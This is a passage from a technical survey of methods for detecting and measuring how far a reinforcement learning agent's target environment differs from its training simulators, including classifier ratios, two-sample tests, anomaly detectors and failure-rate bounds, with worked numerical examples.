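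The mistake is in the proof. Define an operation T that takes any value function and returns the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, using the training dynamics. Let Tₜ do the same with the target's dynamics. The correct values are the ones that these operations leave unchanged, so TQ = Q and TₜQₜ = Qₜ. Let A be the largest difference between TQₜ and TₜQₜ. It measures how much the change in dynamics matters for the value of a single step. Danesh and colleagues correctly derive two facts:

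(1 + δ) × (largest difference between Q and Qₜ) ≥ A,

A ≤ δ(L_R + L_T L_Q) × |φₜ − φ|.

They then replace A in the first line with the right-hand side of the second. That would be valid if A were at least as large as the right-hand side, but the second line only shows that A is no larger, and A is zero for a change of colour.

The first line alone is still a valid lower bound. It shows that values must differ if the new dynamics change the expected value of a step, but it gives no guarantee based on parameters alone. Danesh and colleagues also prove an upper bound, similar to the simulation lemma, showing that a small parameter shift causes at most a proportionally small change in value. That result doesn't establish whether a shift is detectable.

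Even a correct version of the proposition would not justify the threshold. Critics can agree even when the true values in two environments differ, because they may all be wrong by the same amount, as the five networks were about the wet road. Danesh and colleagues concede elsewhere in the same appendix that low variance alone does not show that a target is familiar. Their experiments are therefore the main reason to trust UARL.

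### Measuring the gap in a shared latent space

UARL's variance and the ensemble scores indirectly reflect the difference between environments. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn the difference itself. They train one encoder for simulated states and another for real states, and both convert states into vectors in a shared latent space, where a single dynamics model has to predict transitions from both environments. If the same state leads to different results in simulation and reality, the model can predict both only if the encoders give that state different vectors.

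Another small network learns to convert the real vector of a state into its simulated vector. It starts as the identity function, which leaves every vector unchanged, and should stay close to it if the environments are alike. The estimated gap is the average distance the network moves the vectors of real states.

Lin and Sun tested this on half-cheetah by scaling gravity, torso length or thigh length in the simulator and treating the standard version as the real environment. They used two sets of "real" data. One came from a partly trained agent, and the other contained everything that agent had experienced while learning. In a separate experiment, they trained a policy in the standard version and ran it in each altered one. The table combines the two experiments, with losses calculated from their average returns.

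| Change | Return lost by the policy | Estimated gap, learning data | Estimated gap, trained agent's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity × 1.1 | 8% | 0.32 | 3.5 |
| Gravity × 1.5 | 59% | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Gravity × 2 | 86% | 0.11 | 20.7 |
| Torso × 1.1 | 11% | 0.11 | 2.6 |
| Torso × 1.5 | 50% | 3.5 | 9.6 |
| Torso × 2 | 59% | 20.9 | 30.8 |
| Thigh × 1.1 | 16% | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Thigh × 1.5 | 32% | 1.2 | 248 |
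| Thigh × 2 | 66% | 6.3 | 385 |

The estimated gap usually grows with the size of the change, as Lin and Sun report. But with the learning data, the estimate for doubled gravity was one of the smallest in the table, below the estimate for a 10 percent increase in gravity, even though doubling gravity reduced the policy's return more than any other change. With the trained agent's data, the estimate for thighs 1.5 times as long was 12 times the estimate for doubled gravity, although the longer thighs reduced the return less than half as much. The estimates for the longer thighs also differed by a factor of about 200 between the two datasets.

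Lin and Sun attribute the dependence on data partly to how much the real data overlap with the states that the policy visits as it improves in simulation. Another likely cause is that a latent space has no fixed units, so training can stretch or compress the vectors. An encoder can also absorb some of the difference that the small network is meant to measure.

An agent could reduce the problem with units by converting the vectors back into states and measuring the gap in metres and radians. It would still need enough target data to train an encoder, whereas a frozen ensemble can score the first target transition.

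## Comparing transitions from the two environments directly

An agent with transitions from both environments can compare the two sets directly, instead of measuring how well a model trained on one set predicts the other. If the dynamics are the same, the same action in the same state should produce the same distribution of results, so a different distribution is evidence of different dynamics. But the two sets can also differ because the agent behaved differently while collecting them.

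### The policy confound

Suppose the target environment is an exact copy of a training environment, but the car behaves differently in the two. It drives slowly in 20 percent of its training steps and, planning with γ at 70, in 80 percent of its target steps. Given equal numbers of steps from each, a classifier using only the car's speed can identify the environment correctly 80 percent of the time. The total variation distance between the two speed distributions is 0.6, even though the distance between the dynamics is zero.

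This confound is especially harmful to an agent that acts more cautiously as the estimated distance to the target grows. Acting cautiously raises the estimate, which makes the agent more cautious still.

According to *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026), ordinary tests on joint observations of covariates and response may find a difference solely because the covariates differ. For transitions, the covariates are the state and action, and the response is the next state, so the test should compare next states that follow the same state and action.

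Comparing transitions without the action can miss a real difference between the environments. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) built a small grid in which "up" and "down" swap their effects in one cell of the target. They collected data with a random policy, so each next cell was as common in one environment as in the other. An earlier method that ignored the action failed in every trial, while theirs succeeded in 80 percent.

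In *Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) also leave out the action when they measure how close a training transition lies to the target data, using only its state and next state. That suits their main purpose of finding states worth generating new data for. But as a distance between dynamics, the measure would miss the difference between a dry road and a wet one if braking hard on the wet road slowed the car exactly as much as braking gently on the dry one.

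### Two classifiers and a log ratio

Eysenbach and colleagues' method, DARC (Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers), separates dynamics from behaviour by training two classifiers to predict which environment a transition came from. The transition classifier takes the state, action and next state as input, while the visit classifier takes only the state and action.

Suppose a state-action pair (s, a) occurs f times in the training data and g times in the target data. As before, P and Q are the probabilities of the next state in training and in the target. About f × P(s′|s, a) of the training occurrences lead to s′, and about g × Q(s′|s, a) of the target ones do. An ideal classifier's odds in favour of the target equal the ratio of these counts:

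log-odds of the transition classifier = log [g Q(s′|s, a) / (f P(s′|s, a))],

log-odds of the visit classifier = log [g / f].

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

ℓ = log [Q(s′|s, a) / P(s′|s, a)].

The visit counts cancel, and so does any imbalance between the sizes of the two data sets. The average of ℓ over the target transitions estimates KL(Q‖P), weighted by how often the agent visited each state-action pair in the target.

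The cart's wheels slip with probability 0.1 in training and 0.2 in the target. Suppose the training data contain the command 100 times, with 10 slips, and the target data contain it 50 times, also with 10 slips.

| Result | Transition classifier's log-odds | Visit classifier's log-odds | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | log (10/10) = 0 | log (50/100) = −0.693 | 0.693 |
| No slip | log (40/90) = −0.811 | log (50/100) = −0.693 | −0.118 |

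For a slip, ℓ is log 2 ≈ 0.693, because slips are twice as likely in the target. Averaged over the 50 target transitions, ℓ is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044, which is the KL divergence between the two environments. The transition classifier alone would give an average of −0.65, mostly because there are fewer target examples, and a negative value is meaningless as a distance. DARC performed considerably worse when Eysenbach and colleagues removed its visit classifier.

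They use ℓ to correct rewards rather than to measure distance, adding it to the reward during training in the simulator so that the agent loses reward for transitions that are unlikely in the target. On three of four simulated tasks, the resulting policy matched or beat one trained directly in the target, while using only a tenth to a fifth as much target data.

### Reading the log ratio as a distance

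In one of these tasks, a robot arm had a joint that worked in training but not in the target. Eysenbach and colleagues left out the correction for the first 100,000 steps, and the average of ℓ over the simulated transitions fell steadily as the agent learned to rely on that joint. After they added the correction, the average rose again and reached zero after about a million steps, because the agent had learned to do without the joint. The average of ℓ therefore measures the distance between the environments only for one policy's behaviour, and it has to be estimated again when the caution setting changes.

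Because CARL trains on many environments, the estimate can be far from zero even when the target is one of them. Suppose it practised equally often with poles of five lengths, each responding differently to a push, and the target pole has one of those lengths. Its response has probability 1 in the target but only one fifth in the pooled training data, so ℓ is log 5, or about 1.6, on every transition. To correct for this, the designer can treat held-out training environments as the target one at a time, compute the same average for each, and use the typical result as the zero point.

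The classifiers' inputs should also exclude whether the episode ended. A catastrophe generally doesn't end a CARL episode in pretraining but always does in the target, so a classifier given this information would detect a difference even between otherwise identical environments. Eysenbach and colleagues, by contrast, benefit from treating the rule for ending an episode as part of the dynamics. They had a simulated humanoid practise where falling had no consequence, with a target in which a fall ended the episode. It learned to stay standing for nearly the whole episode, although the task itself gave no reward.

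### When the transitions barely overlap

DARC's theory assumes that every transition possible in the target is also possible in training. A truly unfamiliar target is likely to violate this assumption. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' tasks, for example, a running robot can bounce off an obstacle that is absent from the training simulator. DARC still learned a good policy there, but KL(Q‖P) is a poor measure of distance in this case. It is infinite if the robot ever bounces, and any finite estimate of it depends on the classifier's limits.

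*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains the failure with two normal distributions of standard deviation 1, centred at m and −m. The true log ratio at a point x is 2mx. If the two samples separate perfectly, a logistic classifier can always improve its fit by making its slope steeper, so its estimate grows without limit. When m is 3 and each sample has 100 points, the samples separate perfectly more than three quarters of the time. In practice, early stopping or a cap on the classifier's confidence halts the growth, so the estimated distance depends on the stopping point or the cap.

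*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that classifiers usually estimate density ratios well up to a KL divergence of about 20 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). For larger gaps, reducing the error linearly took exponentially more data in its experiments. A small physical change can produce a divergence of 20 nats. If the next state has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre in both environments, a 6.3-millimetre shift in its mean is enough.

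This is a serious problem for simulators with little randomness, and Eysenbach and colleagues call it DARC's main limitation. They suggest adding noise to the simulator or pooling several training environments. To estimate a distance, a designer could add the same known noise to the recorded next states from both environments. With noise of 1 centimetre, 20 nats corresponds to a shift of 6.3 centimetres, so the amount of noise determines the range of shifts that the estimate can distinguish.

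Too little overlap in states and actions causes a different error. Suppose the cautious car drives at low speeds that it hardly ever used in training. Both classifiers will give a slow transition a probability close to 1 of having come from the target. If the visit classifier gives 0.999 and the transition classifier gives 0.9995, ℓ is 0.69, as large as if the rate of slips had doubled, although the probabilities differ by only 0.0005. Running the cautious planner in the simulator as well would supply the missing slow transitions.

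The 2020 telescoping method extends the range of differences that can be estimated by building a chain of intermediate distributions and estimating a small ratio at each link. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each classifier in the chain is then applied to points unlike its training data, and proposes a single multi-class classifier instead. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) plots histograms of the log ratios for the two samples to check whether they overlap, which takes little computation and would also work for DARC. If they don't overlap, the agent should treat the result as a warning and ignore its exact size.

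Small target samples make all of this worse, because a large classifier can memorise them. Eysenbach and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the classifiers' inputs to prevent this. Both too little and too much noise led to poor performance on the robot arm. An agent estimating distance should also average ℓ over target transitions that the classifiers were not trained on, preferably from separate episodes.

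### Moving one set of outcomes onto the other

Most recent work on shifted dynamics aims to decide which simulated transitions are worth learning from. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) sorts earlier methods by how they treat a doubtful transition: DARC corrects its reward, another method penalises it, and a third discards it. Each method needs an estimate of the gap between the two environments around each transition, which an agent could also use to decide how cautious to be.

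*Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces KL with Wasserstein distance because KL can be ill-defined when the two environments lead to different next states. Its method, CompFlow, uses flows, neural networks that move random samples step by step from one distribution to another.

1. A flow learns to turn random noise into next states like those in the training data, given a state and action.
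2. A second flow starts from those predicted next states and learns to move them to the ones seen in the target. Its training pairs starting points with end points so that the total movement is as small as possible.
3. For any state and action, the estimated gap is the root-mean-square distance that the second flow moves its samples.

The agent never sees enough target transitions from any one state to pair them, so the pairing also penalises matches between transitions with different states or actions. Kong and colleagues avoid confounding from differences in policy by taking every state and action from the target data and using the first flow to generate the corresponding outcome in the training environment. A simulator that can start from any state could supply this outcome directly.

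*Target-Aligned Fusion for Decision-Sequence Learning under Dynamics Shift*, by Wang, Hon and colleagues (2025), omits that step. It weights each simulated transition using the Wasserstein distance between whole transitions, including the state and action. That distance is above zero whenever the agent visited different states in the two environments, even if their dynamics are identical. This is reasonable for choosing training data that resemble the target data, but it would mislead an agent deciding how cautious to be.

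Kong and colleagues tested CompFlow on 27 simulated tasks, allowing 40,000 steps in each target environment. CompFlow's average return was 2,193, compared with 1,920 for a method that used all the old data and ignored the gap. Three methods that estimated the gap in other ways did slightly worse than that, at 1,783 to 1,868, which Kong and colleagues attribute partly to unreliable gap estimates. These returns are only indirect evidence that CompFlow's own estimates are accurate, because it also explores differently.

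CompFlow rewards the agent for visiting states where the estimated gap between the two environments is large, because the agent has the most to learn there. In a target environment where failures can be catastrophic, this would send the agent where its old knowledge is least reliable. A cautious agent would need the same estimate as a penalty instead.

### Gaps that vary across the state space

CompFlow gives a separate gap for each state and action. An average over the whole target can hide a short wet patch, but a planner with the local gaps could drive normally on the dry road and slow down for the patch.

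*Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) estimates the gap between the environments separately for each region of the state space. Its method, LoDADA, groups the target's next states into clusters, usually 30 or 50, and assigns each training transition to the nearest cluster, dropping those that are far from all of them. It then trains a classifier in each cluster to tell training from target transitions by their state and action, and converts the classifier's odds into an estimate of the KL divergence. LoDADA keeps 90, 80 or 70 percent of a cluster's training transitions depending on whether this estimate is low, medium or high.

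LoDADA reverses DARC's comparison by holding the next state roughly fixed and comparing the states and actions that led to it. The two comparisons agree only if both data sets contain the same mix of states and actions. Suppose a car can reach 5 metres per second by accelerating from 4 or by braking from 6, and it does each half the time in training but brakes 90 percent of the time in the target. LoDADA's formula would give this cluster a KL of 0.51 even if the dynamics were identical in both environments. Averaging DARC's ℓ within each region would avoid the error, because the visit classifier would account for the extra braking.

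The experiments support using local estimates, though less clearly than Xia and colleagues suggest. To create local shifts, they divided the training data into 15 regions and added different amounts of noise to different groups of regions. With these local shifts, LoDADA's total score was 29.3 percent higher than the next best method's. Its lead was 15.5 percent when they changed gravity or friction everywhere, so they conclude that local filtering helps more with local shifts. But its lead was 32.7 percent when they changed the robot's body, which also affects the robot's movement everywhere.

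Local estimates need more data than a single average. Xia and colleagues had 1 million training transitions and 5,000 from the target, or about 170 target transitions per cluster with 30 clusters. In one task, results were worse with 100 clusters, which leaves about 50 target transitions in each, and with 10, which groups different dynamics together. Performance held up fairly well with half the target data but dropped noticeably with 10 or 20 percent of it. In cart-pole, 5,000 steps is 100 seconds, far longer than the pole stays up in a target where the agent fails quickly. Regions the agent hasn't visited have no estimate, and the lack of one doesn't mean they are safe.

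### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. A common statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel k(x, y), a similarity that equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k between two training samples + average k between two target samples − 2 × average k between a training sample and a target sample.

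Shuffling the environment labels many times and recomputing the MMD after each shuffle shows how large it could be by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the one from the original labels. It can help detect a change but doesn't measure its size, because it also depends on the amount of data. With enough samples, even a trivial shift gives a p-value near zero, while a huge shift may not be detected after three transitions.

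MMD itself increases with the difference between the environments, but eventually levels off. The table compares it with the other measures for a cart whose stopping point has Gaussian noise of 1 centimetre. The MMD kernel is 10 centimetres wide, and the classifiers have plenty of data but can't give a probability above 0.9999.

| Measure | Shift of 1 cm | 10 cm | 1 m | 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
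| True KL, in nats | 0.5 | 50 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| DARC's estimate of KL | 0.5 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| MMD | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 cm | 10 cm | 1 m | 2 m |

DARC's estimate and MMD both level off at large shifts, so they can show that the target is far from training but not how far. Only Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to the shift.

The drawback of direct comparison is the amount of data it needs. When samples fill d > 2 dimensions, halving the error of a Wasserstein estimate takes about 2ᵈ times as many samples. That is 512 times as many for a full cart-pole transition, which has nine coordinates, and about a trillion times as many for a half-cheetah transition, which has 40. Comparing only next states that follow the same state and action cuts the dimensions to 4 and 17, and the factors to 16 and about 131,000. Real movements usually fill fewer dimensions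 than this, which reduces the factors further. Halving the error of an MMD estimate takes four times the data in any dimension, but unchanged coordinates dilute the changed ones, so small changes become harder to detect.

Correlation reduces the useful data further. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9 that fades steadily with time, 200 steps estimate an average about as precisely as 11 independent ones. Shuffling single steps ignores this correlation and makes differences look more significant than they are. Mittag and colleagues instead swap labels in blocks of 25 steps. *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems* (2020) adapts the MMD test by measuring how quickly the dependence between two points on a trajectory fades. It also notes that deterministic systems generally fail a standard condition for such methods.

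*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, a 2024 paper, proves that when the conditioning variables (here, the state and action) are continuous, no test can limit false alarms for every possible pair of distributions and still have any power to detect a difference. The agent never visits exactly the same state twice, so any difference in results might come from a tiny difference in the states. Tests therefore need an extra assumption, such as that similar states lead to similar results. That assumption is weakest near the sudden changes that cause catastrophes. A simulator that can start from the exact target state makes the problem easier, because the training distribution for that state is then known.

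### Fast detectors that only raise an alarm

In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) propose a detector that uses only states and needs much less computation. Their abstract describes an episode-wise mean, but the algorithm works on windows of 10 steps. For each state coordinate, it computes the window's mean and a kernel similarity between the latest value and the earlier ones. An isolation forest then turns these two numbers into a score. The forest is a set of random decision trees that gives high scores to points that are easy to separate from the rest. DEEDEE averages the scores over the coordinates.

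Aljaafari and colleagues measure accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. DEEDEE beat PEDM, the ensemble detector of Haider and colleagues, on 23 of 24 tests with noise that was correlated over time. Aljaafari and colleagues claim all 24, but their table lists 0.87 for PEDM and 0.82 for DEEDEE in one case of strong noise. DEEDEE also beat DEXTER, a detector that computes 794 features per window, on 16 of the tests. Training DEEDEE took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 for DEXTER. The paper's headline figure of 600 times less computing therefore fits the comparison with DEXTER, while training was about 110 times faster than for PEDM.

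The results are weaker for changes in how a simulated robot arm responds to its commands or moves:

| Change to the arm | PEDM, minor | PEDM, severe | DEEDEE, minor | DEEDEE, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions scaled | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Actions noisy | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Actions offset | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Body mass | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Outside force | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

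DEEDEE detected severe changes no better than minor ones, so its score is a poor measure of how far the target lies from training. On this arm, PEDM detected severe changes much better than minor ones in four of the five cases. DEEDEE also ignores the action, so it does nothing to correct for the policy confound. If a car slows down out of caution, its mean speed changes and DEEDEE may raise an alarm.

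Mittag and colleagues' November 2026 detector, ACTI, does use the action. It began with an idea from physics, that one can recognise some processes by how different they look in reverse. A forward model predicts the next state from the state and action, and a reverse model works back from the next state and action to the state. The raw signal is

i(t) = log (forward model's likelihood) − log (reverse model's likelihood).

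Some transitions are hard to predict in either direction, and the subtraction should cancel that shared difficulty. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations i(t) lies from its normal value at that time step, whether above or below, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

Across six environments, ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors, at 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. With thresholds set to catch 95 percent of abnormal steps, ACTI raised false alarms on 13 percent of normal steps, while PEDM did so on 22 percent. ACTI took 1.7 microseconds to score a transition and PEDM took 222. Both took about 12 steps to raise an alarm, or roughly a quarter of a second in cart-pole.

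The reverse model was unnecessary. A version with only the forward model had practically the same AUROC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it over the original. This simpler version is a prediction-error score with careful correction and averaging. Using the action added only 0.01 to AUROC, probably because the tested policies nearly always took the same action in the same state, so the action added little information. In Eysenbach and colleagues' grid, where actions were random, using the action was essential. It is likely to help an agent whose plans change with its caution setting more than it helped these fixed policies.

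ACTI's main results also provide little evidence about changed dynamics. Three of the four faults they cover corrupt the recorded observations, and the fourth is a stuck actuator. In separate tests that scaled the movement itself, ACTI reached an AUROC of 0.96 on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. Its score is continuous and might rise with the size of a change, but AUROC only measures whether abnormal steps score higher than normal ones. Until someone compares the score with known distances, an agent can use it to decide when to become more cautious, but not how cautious to be.

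## Judging the shift by returns and failures

Scores based on models or classifiers can rise with any change in the transitions, including changes that don't matter to the task, such as static on a television screen. An agent can ignore such changes by instead using trials in the target to estimate how much return it loses compared with training. If it fails much more often in the target, something that matters to the task has changed, even if the agent can't tell what.

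### A guaranteed cost in training

Recognising an unusual failure rate requires knowing the agent's normal one. The failure rate in the training environments underestimates it, because training fitted the policy to them. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, correct for this with PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory, which gives an upper bound on how much worse a policy can do in new environments of the same kind. They assign each trial a cost between 0 and 1. If failures are assigned 1 and successes 0, the average cost is the failure rate.

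They start with a probability distribution over policies, chosen before training. Training on m sample environments shifts the distribution towards policies with low costs, and they then draw one policy from it and keep that policy. With probability at least 1 − η, its expected cost in new environments from the training distribution is at most

bound = average cost in training + √[(D + log(2√m / (η/2)³)) / 2m].

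D measures how far training moved the distribution over policies, so a policy that owes more to the particular sample gets a looser bound. The agent then runs the policy in n target environments. If the average cost there exceeds the bound, the probability of a result at least that bad without any shift is at most

exp(−2n × (average cost in target − bound)²).

A small value is evidence of a shift. The calculation requires independent draws of environments in both training and the target, a cost that the robot can measure at the end of each trial, and a policy that stays fixed. CARL refits its models as it runs, so a designer would have to freeze them during the test.

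A target counts as shifted if the policy's expected cost there is higher than its average in training. If an agent does worse than average on short poles, a pole of length 0.4 would count as shifted even though the agent trained on that length. This definition is reasonable for deciding how cautious the agent should be, but it measures how difficult the target is rather than how unfamiliar it is.

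### What the guarantees cover

A second version of the test controls both kinds of error. It flags a shift only if the average cost in the target exceeds the upper bound on the training cost by more than √(log(1/η′) / 2n), which limits the false-positive rate to η + η′. It classifies the target as familiar if the average cost is below a lower bound on the training cost by more than the same margin, which limits the false-negative rate in the same way. Otherwise, it returns "unknown".

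"Unknown" never counts as an error, so the false-negative guarantee doesn't limit how often a real shift goes undetected. A detector that always answered "unknown" would satisfy both guarantees. A good policy also makes it hard to declare a target familiar. Suppose the failure rate in training is known to be exactly 10 percent, and η′ is 0.04. Even if the robot never fails in the target, the margin takes 161 trials to shrink to 0.1.

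Farid and colleagues also interpret the false-positive rate as the probability that a flagged target is really familiar, but that probability depends on how common shifts are. If 50 of 1,000 deployments involve a real shift, and the test catches all 50 but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 950, about half of its flags are false.

### How much a few trials can show

Suppose the training guarantee is a failure rate of at most 10 percent, and the agent fails in three of its first five target trials. Without a shift, the probability of three or more failures is at most

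10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

This is strong evidence of a shift. The exponential formula gives 0.082 for the same result, which is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. The formula is looser because it has to hold for any cost between 0 and 1, so the exact binomial calculation is better when each trial either succeeds or fails.

Success is much weaker evidence. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in ten trials is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.26. Ten successes in a row therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 26 percent, a limit more than twice the training guarantee.

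| Trials | Failures needed to flag a shift | Chance of a flag if the true rate is 30% | Chance of a flag if it is 60% | Upper limit on the rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 16% | 68% | 45% |
| 10 | 4 | 35% | 95% | 26% |
| 20 | 5 | 76% | over 99% | 14% |
| 50 | 10 | 96% | over 99% | 6% |

A rise in the failure rate from 10 to 30 percent would be serious, but five trials would usually be too few to detect it. Twenty trials would probably be enough, since the agent would fail six of them on average. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10 percent takes 29 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299.

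### Mugs, bowls and a drone in the wind

Farid and colleagues trained a policy for a robot arm on 500 simulated mugs. A grasp succeeded if the arm lifted the mug 10 centimetres without its palm touching it. They report a bound of 0.1 with η = 0.01. (Their published formula cannot give a bound this low. With m = 500, the square root alone is at least 0.14, so the figure must come from a tighter calculation or be a mistake. With a bound of 0.14, three failures in five trials would still have a probability of only 0.022.)

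When bowls replaced the mugs, the test flagged a shift after four grasps in simulation and three on a real arm. Mugs were also placed over areas wider than the 10 centimetres used in training. With ten real grasps at each width, the test flagged a shift only for the widest area, 50 centimetres across.

In the second experiment, a drone avoided obstacles using a depth image, with ten real flights in each condition. The test did not flag the real drone in still air, so the gap between simulator and reality had no detectable effect on the task. It flagged the strongest wind from a fan, about 5 metres per second. It did not flag narrower gaps between obstacles, which the researchers had intended to be harder. Ten flights gave an upper limit of 0.19 on the probability of such a result without a shift.

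A simulated comparison shows the advantage of measuring costs. In one set of environments with four randomly placed obstacles, the drone's expected cost was almost the same as in training. Two standard detectors, which look for low confidence in the policy's output, still flagged 100 and 98.6 percent of the test sets as shifted, while the cost-based test flagged 0.1 percent. The standard detectors also couldn't have detected the wind, because it doesn't appear in the depth image.

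### Evidence that doesn't require a crash

The main objection is that the agent has to fail to produce this evidence. With a bound of 0.1, the exponential formula can flag a shift after three grasps only if all three fail, and after four only if at least three do. Dropping a bowl does little harm, but CARL is meant for targets where each failure is serious. Farid and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing predicted costs in future.

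Their drone experiment already offers a partial solution, because its cost depends on near misses:

cost = max(0, 1 − (distance to nearest obstacle) / (threshold distance)).

With a threshold of 500 millimetres, passing 200 millimetres from an obstacle has a cost of 0.6. If the training bound is 0.2 and the average cost over ten flights is 0.6, the exponential formula gives 0.041, which is low enough to raise a flag even if the drone never touches anything. A similar cost in CARL could use the car's distance from the road's edge or the pole's largest tilt.

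This approach needs complete trials in the target, a sensor that measures the margin of safety, and failures that give some warning. If a tyre grips normally until it suddenly slides, a car may go from a comfortable margin to a crash within one trial. Graded costs still give more information per trial than a simple success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines them with sequential tests, which stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, and finds that both reduce the number of trials needed to compare robot policies.

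Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, train a network to predict a failure using only recent sensor readings from the current trial, so that a drone can stop before it crashes. They bound the network's rates of missed failures and false alarms in new environments from the training distribution, but the guarantee doesn't cover a target environment outside that distribution.

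### Falling rewards within an episode

When an agent receives rewards throughout an episode, a decline can be detected before the episode ends. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, test whether a fixed agent's rewards have begun to fall. They use recorded training episodes to estimate the mean and variance of the reward at each time step, and the correlations between rewards at different steps. They then sum the new rewards, giving less weight to noisy steps.

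Suppose an episode has two independent steps whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a change in the environment lowers both rewards by 1. The unweighted total drops by 2, about a fifth of its standard deviation. If the noisier step is given a weight of 0.01, the weighted total drops by about one standard deviation, so the change is easier to detect. Greenberg and Mannor prove that their weights are optimal if rewards are normally distributed and fall equally at every step.

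The test runs 10 to 40 times per episode, which creates many chances for a false alarm. The threshold is therefore set using long sequences of randomly chosen training episodes, so that only 5 percent of the sequences raise an alarm when all the tests are run on them. In the experiments, the false alarm rate stayed close to 5 percent per 30 or 50 episodes.

The only target data this method needs is the rewards, and part of one episode can be enough. It also needs many episodes from the training environment. The experiments used 3,000 to 10,000, though 300 gave reasonable results on half-cheetah. A simulator can supply these easily, provided it runs the agent at the caution setting used in the target.

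On three simulated tasks, the new tests usually detected changes sooner and more often than standard ones. With a pendulum, a test on the plain average missed even a tripling of the control cost. The new tests always caught it, usually within a few episodes. The new tests had more trouble with a longer pendulum, because the most heavily weighted rewards rose slightly while others fell. Running several tests in parallel largely solved this. With a shorter pendulum, the new tests could raise an alarm even when the average reward went up, so an alarm doesn't always mean a loss of return.

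The method also depends on rewards that drop before a failure. If an agent earns one point for every step that its pole stays up, its reward stays the same until the pole falls, so the test can give no warning. A reward that decreases as the pole tilts would work better.

### Correcting the simulator with logged data

An agent can also estimate its return in the target before acting there. *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell, 2021) uses simulated transitions and transitions that another controller has already recorded in the target to estimate the ratio Q(s′|s, a) / P(s′|s, a), whose logarithm DARC estimates with its two classifiers. It then runs the policy in the simulator and multiplies each reward by the ratios of all the transitions that led to it.

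Suppose a cart fails if its wheels slip on both of two moves. The wheels slip with probability 0.1 in the simulator, so 1 percent of simulated episodes end in failure. In the target they slip with probability 0.2, so the ratio for a slip is 2 and each failed episode has a weight of 2 × 2 = 4. This correctly predicts a 4 percent failure rate in the target without requiring any failures there.

The method multiplies ratios, so their errors multiply too. If every ratio is 5 percent too high, the weight is 3.4 times too high after 25 steps and about 130 times too high after 100. Katdare and colleagues prove an error bound that grows exponentially with episode length, and they recommend keeping episodes to around 100 steps. According to their analysis, halving the error in the estimated ratios takes 16 times as many transitions.

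In cart-pole, researchers used a simulator with gravity of 10 metres per second squared to predict returns at 7.5, 10, 12.5 and 15. The predictions were close to the true returns for a range of policies but got worse as the difference between the environments grew. The researchers warn that the method generalises badly in cart-pole if the logged data are poor. On a real robot arm, the average return was −0.911. The simulator predicted −1.181 and the corrected simulator −1.095, so the correction removed only about a third of the error, reducing it from about 30 percent to 20 percent.

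Estimating returns from logged data is attractive for an agent like CARL because the agent could compare several settings of γ before choosing one. But the estimates would be least reliable near catastrophes, since the controller that produced the data presumably avoided them.

### Policies in the right order

Robotics researchers have recently studied whether simulated tests can predict real performance. Most studies compare several policies in one setting and report how well their simulated and real success rates agree. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their order. Mean maximum rank violation takes, for each policy, the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across policies. It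 is 0 when the simulator ranks all the policies correctly.

By these measures the best simulators do very well. *RoboWorld* (2026), which generates its simulation with a neural network, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies. *DREAM* (2026) ranked three policies perfectly on both of its tasks, with Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but its simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in all but one case. With errors of that size, a simulated failure rate of 20 percent would correspond to a real rate of 6 to 13 percent, a twofold range that could easily justify different caution settings.

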